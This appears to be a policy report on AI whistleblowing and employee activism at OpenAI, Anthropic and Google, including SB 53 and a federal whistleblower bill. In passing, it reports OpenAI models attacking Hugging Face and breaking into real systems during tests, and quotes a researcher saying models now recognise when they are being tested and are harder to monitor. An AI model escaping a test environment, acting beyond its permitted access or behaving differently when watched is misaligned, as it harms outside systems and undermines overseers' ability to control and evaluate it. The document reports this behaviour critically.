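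4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to take concerns to the public.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Anonymous signatures are weaker evidence because readers can't check what the signatories knew or why they signed. However, their anonymity suggests that OpenAI's promise twelve days earlier had not reassured everyone. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio,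 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which gave the anonymous signatories some credibility.

OpenAI's changes to its exit agreements match much of the first principle, but they came before the letter, so it cannot have caused them. At most, it made reversing them more awkward. The remaining principles would have been harder for a company to accept, because they would give outsiders a way to learn about its problems. California later made part of the second principle compulsory, so a company that now offers an anonymous reporting channel there may only be obeying the law.

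The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. That doubt was fair, since OpenAI's charity had been in control when the company wrote the exit agreements. Yet less than a year later, four of the signatories went to court to defend the charity's control.

### The former employees' brief on nonprofit control

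On April 11, 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal judge to let 12 former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). An amicus brief lets someone who is not a party to a case inform the court. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* names all twelve, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had signed the 2024 letter.

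The former employees told the court that the charity's control of OpenAI was a key reason they and many others had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. The Decoder reports that they also said this control had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety. On this account, nonprofit control was part of what OpenAI offered researchers who could have worked elsewhere, and OpenAI now planned to take it away after benefiting from their work.

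People can report their own reasons for taking a job more reliably than their colleagues' reasons. The twelve are also the former employees most likely to have cared about nonprofit control, because they defended it. Many employees had sided with Altman when the charity's board fired him. They may have valued nonprofit control and thought the board had misused it, but the episode makes it doubtful that most staff considered the charity's authority essential.

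One of the twelve, Todor Markov, also accused Altman of misleading employees and pointed to the company's confidentiality agreements. The exit agreements were still damaging OpenAI's credibility a year after the company withdrew them.

The judge refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims, and she found that the brief's factual assertions did not help with the legal questions before her. At that stage, a court generally assumes that the facts a plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so additional facts from former employees can't help much, even if they are accurate. Their evidence would have been more useful at a trial.

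The brief still put their argument on the public record 24 days before OpenAI announced that its charity would stay in control. But five of the twelve former employees also signed the "Not for Private Gain" letter, and there is no sign that the brief had any effect beyond that of the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later reported more than 125 million views, a measure that can count the same person more than once.

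Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab". He left Anthropic after only four months. Employees there must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, so he left with none. He therefore had no financial reason to praise the company, but he also risked less money by criticizing it than Kokotajlo had risked at OpenAI.

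Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. That admission makes him more credible, but it also means his warning was a forecast rather than a report of misconduct at Anthropic. He based part of it on experience, saying that models had become harder to monitor and now routinely recognized when researchers were testing them.

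The best support for Coxon's warning came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Hubinger's public reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so nobody could dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

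Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been calling for AI regulation, so Coxon may have influenced the timing of his announcement more than his reasons for it.

The resignation is hard to link to any change in Anthropic's governance. Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested they might have to stop improving their models for a time. He did not ask for different directors or a new legal duty, and Anthropic could have done what he wanted without changing who controls it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some tests over the summer, after disclosing that their models had broken into real computer systems. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority on Anthropic's board was part of its original design.

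Coxon chose a good moment, by the reasoning about deadlines, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes bad publicity riskier for a company than usual. But he gave investors and regulators nothing specific to demand before the sale, so even if an enormous audience agreed with him, it would have no obvious way to make Anthropic act.

### What California's SB 53 protects

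In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which protects some people who report dangers at AI companies. The protections took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

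The law covers employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This plainly includes members of a safety team, but it may not include an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work, and it does not mention former employees. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents, so the outside experts companies hire to test their models have no protection under this part of the law.

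The first of two things a covered employee can report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

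The second is a breach of the law's transparency rules, however little harm it causes. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so an employee can report a company for breaking its own plan. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they say that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

Employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director it accuses.

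An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps employees, because employers usually have another reason ready. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

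These remedies might not have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, the month the law took effect. If her report had qualified, OpenAI would have had to meet that high standard of proof. But her concerns were about child safety, which would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so she might have had to show that OpenAI had broken a transparency rule.

The law matches some of the demands in the 2024 letter much better than others.

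| 2024 demand | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no threat to vested equity | Bans contracts and retaliation that stop covered employees reporting to officials or managers, but still allows clauses against public criticism |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization | Anonymous internal channel at the largest developers and access to the attorney general's hotline, but no independent organization |
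| Freedom to raise concerns in public | None |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | None |

California adopted the parts about raising concerns with officials and managers, but not those about raising them publicly. SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's posts, and a company could still ask a departing employee never to criticize it in public.

The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), traces the whistleblower rules to a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also contained whistleblower protections. It does not mention the 2024 letter. The experts pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, which is much the same gap that the letter had described. They may have got the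 idea from the letter, but lawyers had also studied that gap in other industries. Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, and the organization registered its support for SB 53.

Business groups objected that California already protected people who report illegal acts, and that a single industry did not need its own rules. They also called "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is risky. The first objection does not address the expert group's concern about dangerous acts that are legal. The second is more persuasive, because an employee who has to guess whether a judge will agree about the danger may say nothing. Anthropic, the only frontier AI developer on the committee's list of supporters, named the whistleblower protections among the bill's benefits.

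### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration through contracts signed before the dispute arose.

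They use the Hugging Face attack to show what difference this could make. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government agency. To be protected under the federal bill, the employee would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific. Under SB 53, the employee would need to have a job the law covers and reasonable cause to believe that the test risked mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, or that OpenAI had broken a transparency rule.

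The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the coverage of contractors comes from a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both houses. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Support from both parties may help, but Grassley, a Republican, will no longer lead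 the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Did specific disclosures work faster than general warnings?

| Disclosure | What it rested on | Closest change that followed | Time | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Contracts and leaked papers | OpenAI withdrew the threat to equity and released most former staff | 6 days | Pressure from current staff |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Signatories' experience | California enacted SB 53 | Nearly 16 months | SB 1047 and the governor's expert group |
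| Amicus brief, April 2025 | Signatories' reasons for joining | OpenAI said its charity would keep control | 24 days | Attorneys general and a financing deadline |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | His forecast | A senator promised a bill | 1 day | The senator's existing support for regulation |

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best evidence that documents produce faster change. After the first story, Altman promised not to take anyone's equity but said he had not known about the provision. After the leaked documents appeared, the company also released most former employees from their promise of silence. This sequence is consistent with the documents having mattered, but current staff were also growing more concerned during the same few days.

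The comparison is less convincing because the groups wanted different things. OpenAI could end the scandal by giving up a power that it said it had never used. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted companies to tolerate the publication of confidential information, which few would accept quickly, however good the evidence. Passing a law also takes longer than changing a company's policy, but a law binds every developer it covers, and a company can't withdraw it.

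The exit agreements also affected employees' own money, so staff who disagreed about the dangers of AI had a common interest in keeping their shares. A leaked document about a safety test might not unite them, even if it were just as specific.

The amicus brief is also evidence that specific demands are not enough. The former employees opposed a particular transaction and explained exactly what it would remove, but the judge would not accept their brief. The change they wanted came soon afterward because two attorneys general could obstruct the deal.

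Four cases are too few to separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of an easy demand. OpenAI could satisfy its critics in May 2024 with a message to former employees, but satisfying Coxon might have required Anthropic to stop improving its models while its competitors continued.

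## What current employees have won by acting together

Current employees of an AI developer can stop its work, a power that former employees lack. Since 2018, employees of Google and OpenAI have used that power to end a military contract, close an ethics council and reinstate OpenAI's dismissed chief executive. The reinstatement was their largest victory, and it reversed a decision by the charity responsible for overseeing OpenAI. Employees have also pressed OpenAI's president over a political donation, and more than a thousand AI workers have asked the US government to slow the industry.

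### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call. Greg Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned as president the same day, which left four directors: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They spent the weekend in talks with Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, but Fortune (2023) reported that the talks failed. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new subsidiary.

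On Monday, November 20, OpenAI staff began circulating a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter's demands. The signatories wanted the directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, the signatories might leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job.

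The count rose quickly that day. The Associated Press (2023) saw a copy of the letter with signatures from a majority of the company's 770 employees, though it could not confirm that every signatory worked there. By the end of Monday, 747 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Three of the four directors were still holding out. The fourth, Sutskever, had signed the letter and publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which drew on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

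Four days after firing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and Brockman returned too. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, three of the four directors who had removed Altman, left the board. Taylor became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined. The staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not join.

The employees' threat to quit was unusually credible. Quitting normally means finding a new job and losing your colleagues, but Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Because nearly everyone signed, no employee had to worry about being the only one to leave. The board could have replaced ten researchers, but probably not 747 people who together knew how everything at OpenAI worked.

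The threat may have been partly a bluff. The letter said only that the signatories "may choose to resign", and many reportedly had little wish to work for Microsoft. They also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at a reported $86 billion. A collapse would have ruined that sale, so some may have wanted Altman back mainly to save the company. But the directors could not test the threat without risking the whole company.

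Testimony given in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit supports the view that Altman was reinstated because of fears that OpenAI would collapse. Murati said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman because he shared that worry, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. The directors had looked for an alternative, and Sutskever confirmed that they met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

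The staff had help from investors and Microsoft. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also trying to get Altman back. The staff's threat to leave depended on Microsoft's offer, and Microsoft's leverage depended on the staff, because hiring two executives would have been worth much less to it than hiring the people who built the models. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the staff's threat from those of Microsoft's offer.

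### What the victory did to the charity's oversight

The letter's signatories complained that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and took this as proof that the board was unfit. But the statement is a defensible account of the directors' duty, because a charity's directors need not keep its business alive if the business no longer serves the charity's purpose. This does not settle whether these directors were right to fire Altman.

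In November 2023, the board gave the staff almost none of its evidence against Altman, and even Murati, who wanted him to stay, had to press the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering material on what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and his document for the board ran to 52 pages. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that directors and executives also described his resistance to the board's oversight.

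If the directors had explained their decision better, some employees might not have signed the letter, though perhaps too few to change the result. Most of the staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors they didn't, with their shares and their colleagues' jobs at risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes, so his account is evidence of how the episode looked to a worried employee, not of why each director left. The charity kept its legal right to fire the chief executive, but anyone who joined its board afterward knew that three of the four directors who last used that right had lost their seats within a week.

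The staff letter changed the board but not who held legal control. It did weaken that control in practice, which is the opposite of what former employees wanted when they later defended the charity in court.

### Google's military contract and ethics council

Google's employees had already shown that a small part of a workforce could influence a very large company. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. By early April 2018, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of signers later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

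On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but he said Google would keep working with the military in other areas. Google let the contract run out instead of canceling it, and it promised less than the letter had asked for, because much warfare technology is not a weapon.

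Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed roughly 85,000 people at the time, so fewer than 5% had signed. They probably succeeded because the contract was small by Google's standards and Google risked losing AI researchers, who were scarce and badly needed. Haydn Belfield attributes the successes of AI workers in those years to that scarcity.

The next dispute ended even faster. On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. On April 4, Google closed the whole council.

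The employees had asked Google only to remove one member, but Google closed the whole council. The council could not have stopped any project, so closing it did not weaken oversight much. Still, staff pressure had again left a company with less outside scrutiny than it had planned.

The pledge on weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google removed from its principles the list of uses it would not pursue. It cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Nobody outside Google could hold it to the pledge, so the pledge lasted only as long as managers thought it worth keeping. It still kept Google out of some work for more than six years, which is a long time in this industry.

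### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Military work divided OpenAI's staff in early 2026. Anthropic had rejected an updated Pentagon contract because it thought the wording did not respect its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk". Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems.

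Dagens' *OpenAI employees voice concerns over classified AI contract* describes how OpenAI employees reacted. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, wanted independent lawyers to review the contract. Another employee told CNN anonymously that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for its stand. Employees of OpenAI and other competitors also signed an open letter about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

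By Monday Altman had announced new wording to stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's services for surveillance programs. The wording he shared did not mention autonomous weapons. He admitted that OpenAI's leaders had handled the announcement badly.

Three days is fast for a change to a government contract, but the staff were not the only critics. Outside observers had already found gaps in the published text, and activists had chalked slogans on the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices. There is no record of an organized threat to resign, but praise for a competitor that is hiring can worry managers as much as a threat. OpenAI kept the contract and changed the part it could easily clarify.

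### The dispute over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It backs candidates who favor the AI industry and has spent heavily against some who want to regulate it. The committee said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Brockman said the donations were personal. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), some OpenAI employees saw them as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

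The disagreement went on for months. In February 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* cited a WIRED report that some staff were uncomfortable. In May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting, which one of them described to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff messages obtained by Semafor included a warning that the connection was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026).

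*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for employees on June 1. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has never given money to a super PAC, that it does not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group speaks for it. It also criticizes "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

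About ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the committee had become. He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only at the end of September, when the *New York Times* obtained the message.

The staff's campaign is a likely cause, since Brockman cited its effect on OpenAI's people as a reason. But he also had his own doubts, and said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the committee's spending decisions. In November he told a Wall Street Journal conference that he and his wife believed safety and innovation "go hand-in-hand", and that people had come to see the committee as opposed to that. This explanation concerns the committee's image more than its conduct, and his critics had done much to shape that image.

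The dates are consistent with both causes. The committee had told the *Times* in February to expect the second $25 million in the first quarter, but the money had not arrived by the end of March. Brockman was therefore late or already hesitating before the tense meeting in May. Staff had been uncomfortable since at least February, so any hesitation might have been a response to colleagues.

Two others have claimed some credit, though both had an obvious interest in doing so. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal. Seven current OpenAI employees gave the group more than $215,000, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), but those gifts became public in July, a month after Brockman's message. Representative Greg Casar, who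 leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had made the committee toxic, according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*.

The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reported that Meta also took back $25 million of its political money that summer and called this an adjustment. Perhaps AI companies and their leaders generally found election spending less attractive by then. But the refunds came after Brockman's message, and Meta gave no further reason.

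The newsletter Obsolete is more skeptical about what the staff won. It argues that OpenAI's leaders wanted to fight regulation without employees feeling responsible for it, and that the June statement was meant to reassure them. Transformer found some support for this. The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the committee, and the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and the committee deny that the company ever gave them money. Even if Obsolete is right, the staff had leverage, because OpenAI would not have needed to reassure employees it could easily replace.

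A change in OpenAI's lobbying may matter more than the canceled gift. Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and could manage without Brockman's second payment. Employees had expressed disappointment that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability. In the following weeks, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger safety bill, SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence but has no document showing that the employees caused the change.

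None of this changed OpenAI's structure. Brockman, an officer of the company, decided against a personal donation, and OpenAI published a statement and changed its position on a bill. OpenAI could change its position again, and the phrase "at this time" leaves Brockman free to donate next year.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of several frontier AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace the development of AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, signatory Jasmine Wang counted 1,386 names and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at such companies, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The percentage depends heavily on who counts as a frontier employee, but even half that share would be remarkable for a request to slow down one's own industry.

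Unlike the other staff letters, the petition was addressed to the government, which can bind every developer at once. But the signatories had no leverage over the government, because it wouldn't lose staff if they resigned from companies such as OpenAI. After meeting AI executives in the fall, President Donald Trump said the industry should have no government guardrails and could police itself, Truthout reports.

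For the same reason, a company can endorse such a petition while sacrificing almost nothing. It does not have to change anything until the government acts, its competitors would have to follow the same rule, and its staff see that their managers agree with them. It would sacrifice something if it also accepted a limit in the meantime, or lobbied for a specific bill that its investors disliked.

Companies can allow outside inspection without waiting for the government. In the fall Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, according to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.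 Under both arrangements, outsiders may leak secrets or publish something embarrassing. Neither arrangement shows that the petition worked, since researchers had been asking for outside access for other reasons.

The same fall, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. A commentator quoted by thezvi called all three central to "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI told the *Journal* that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for speaking out. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In an open letter, they warned that their former colleagues might now be afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

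Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose account is right. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more cautious if the company does not explain what conduct it prohibits. According to Wang, OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter, which asked them to keep working with outside auditors and to make sure people can still monitor the company's models. They did not offer the three their jobs back. Wang urged the remaining staff to "take a stand", but thezvi had seen no public comment from any of them.

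### What made staff pressure work

| Case | Exit threat | Time to a result | Outcome | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Very strong: 97% signed, with jobs waiting | About 2 days from the letter | Changed board | Yes, Altman still runs the company |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Moderate: about a dozen resigned | About 2 months | Changed policy | Contract ended, but the weapons pledge lapsed in 2025 |
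| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Weak | 9 days from the announcement | Advisory body closed | Yes |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Only implied | 3 days | Changed contract wording | Too early to tell |
| Leading the Future, 2026 | Implied: warnings about losing people to Anthropic | Weeks after the May meeting | Changed an officer's conduct | Easy to reverse |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | None | No result yet | None | Not applicable |

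Employees won the largest change with their strongest threat, but they did not always need a strong one. Google closed its ethics council in nine days, although few people, if any, were going to resign over it. Google gave up very little by closing it. OpenAI's staff needed a much stronger threat in 2023 because they wanted directors to leave the board and admit a serious mistake.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date, and added no safeguards. The employees were right about the danger, but two people writing privately had little leverage,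 and their request might have delayed a product. Hundreds of colleagues making the same complaint would have been harder to ignore, though a delay would have cost OpenAI just as much.

Results seem to last longer when they are harder to undo. Google's council stayed closed because the company would have had to recruit a new one and face the same protest. To drop the weapons pledge, Google only had to publish a new web page. Staff also lose some of their power after they win, because people move on and a company can wait for a calmer year to reverse its decision.

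Employees did not win control over who appoints the directors, or a duty that an outsider could enforce, in any of these cases, and they hardly asked for either. In the 2023 letter, employees named the directors they preferred but did not claim any right for staff to choose the next ones. Google's employees wanted a policy and got one, but they got no say in whether the company could later withdraw it. A staff-elected director or a required vote before a pledge lapses would have been much harder to win, because managers would have been giving up power permanently. Employees would have had the best chance of winning such a right in the few days when the company could not do without them.

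## How companies respond to their critics

In 2025, OpenAI responded to its outside critics by setting up a commission of civic leaders, sending California's attorney general a 13-page rebuttal of one coalition's petition, and serving subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits. It could have ignored most of these critics, unlike its staff in November 2023, whom it needed to keep operating.

These responses took money and managers' time, so they are some evidence of what OpenAI thought could hurt it. But a forceful response doesn't prove that a campaign is working. A company may overestimate its critics, or mistake them for agents of a more dangerous opponent. It may also fight a weak group to discourage stronger ones, since companies in Baron and Diermeier's model have a reason to look unyielding.

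### The nonprofit commission

OpenAI convened its commission in April 2025, the same month the California coalition filed its petition. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem with a new nonprofit advisory board* lists the members: the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political and financial adviser Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross, president of the California Endowment. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, coordinated their work. The Blue Cross conversion had created Ross's foundation, so he knew what charity could gain from a nonprofit's restructuring.

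OpenAI asked the commission how its "philanthropy can address long-term systemic issues", whereas the coalition was asking who should control the charity's assets.

*Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano et al., July 16, 2025) urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety and accountability. It also proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would bring AI expertise to charities. According to Newsday, the recommendations were nonbinding and went beyond grantmaking to include keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control. OpenAI had already promised to do that ten weeks earlier, so the report could not have caused the decision, though Huerta, Lozano and colleagues may have argued for it in private before then.

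OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta that it had increased its contact with nonprofits and created the commission "especially in the face of such detractors". It had just described these detractors as powerful and having money at stake, and the only one it named there was Elon Musk. Criticism therefore probably helped bring about the commission, but not all of the credit belongs to the coalition.

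The day after OpenAI's board published the report, the company announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that OpenAI said in March 2026 it would put $1 billion a year into Alzheimer's research, child safety and other causes. The annual sum is large for the recipients but less than 0.8% of the value of the Foundation's stake at the recapitalization.

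McDonnell and King found that companies facing boycotts publicize more good works, and OpenAI's giving fits that pattern. The giving did not satisfy the coalition, which asked Bonta in May 2026 for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

### The letter of May 15, 2025

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) answers the coalition's petition but was aimed at California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who could still obstruct the restructuring. It argues mainly that OpenAI needed more capital to keep up with its competitors. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI said that "many potential investors" had turned down its recent funding rounds because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand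 equity interests", and that those who did invest had attached conditions. It warned that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI.

Obsolete, the newsletter that obtained the letter, said in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that the letter contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. A reader objected that both could be true, since some investors can stay out of a round that others are eager to join. The author conceded that "contradicted" was too strong.

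Obsolete also attributed the investors' refusals to OpenAI's unusual governance. In that passage of the letter, however, OpenAI complained about the kind of shares it could offer and didn't say that investors objected to a charity being in charge. SoftBank's finance chief seemed untroubled by the revised plan, telling analysts that "nothing has really changed". This supports the view that OpenAI could keep the charity in control without losing its funding. Still, OpenAI wanted Bonta's consent, which gave it a strong reason to make the investors sound reluctant, and it named none of those who had declined.

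In its letter replying to the petitioners, OpenAI first said that it valued the work of civic leaders, then that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Musk had not signed the petition, but by Obsolete's count his name appears nearly 20 times in the letter. Meanwhile, OpenAI's representatives were emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the letter and the email to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

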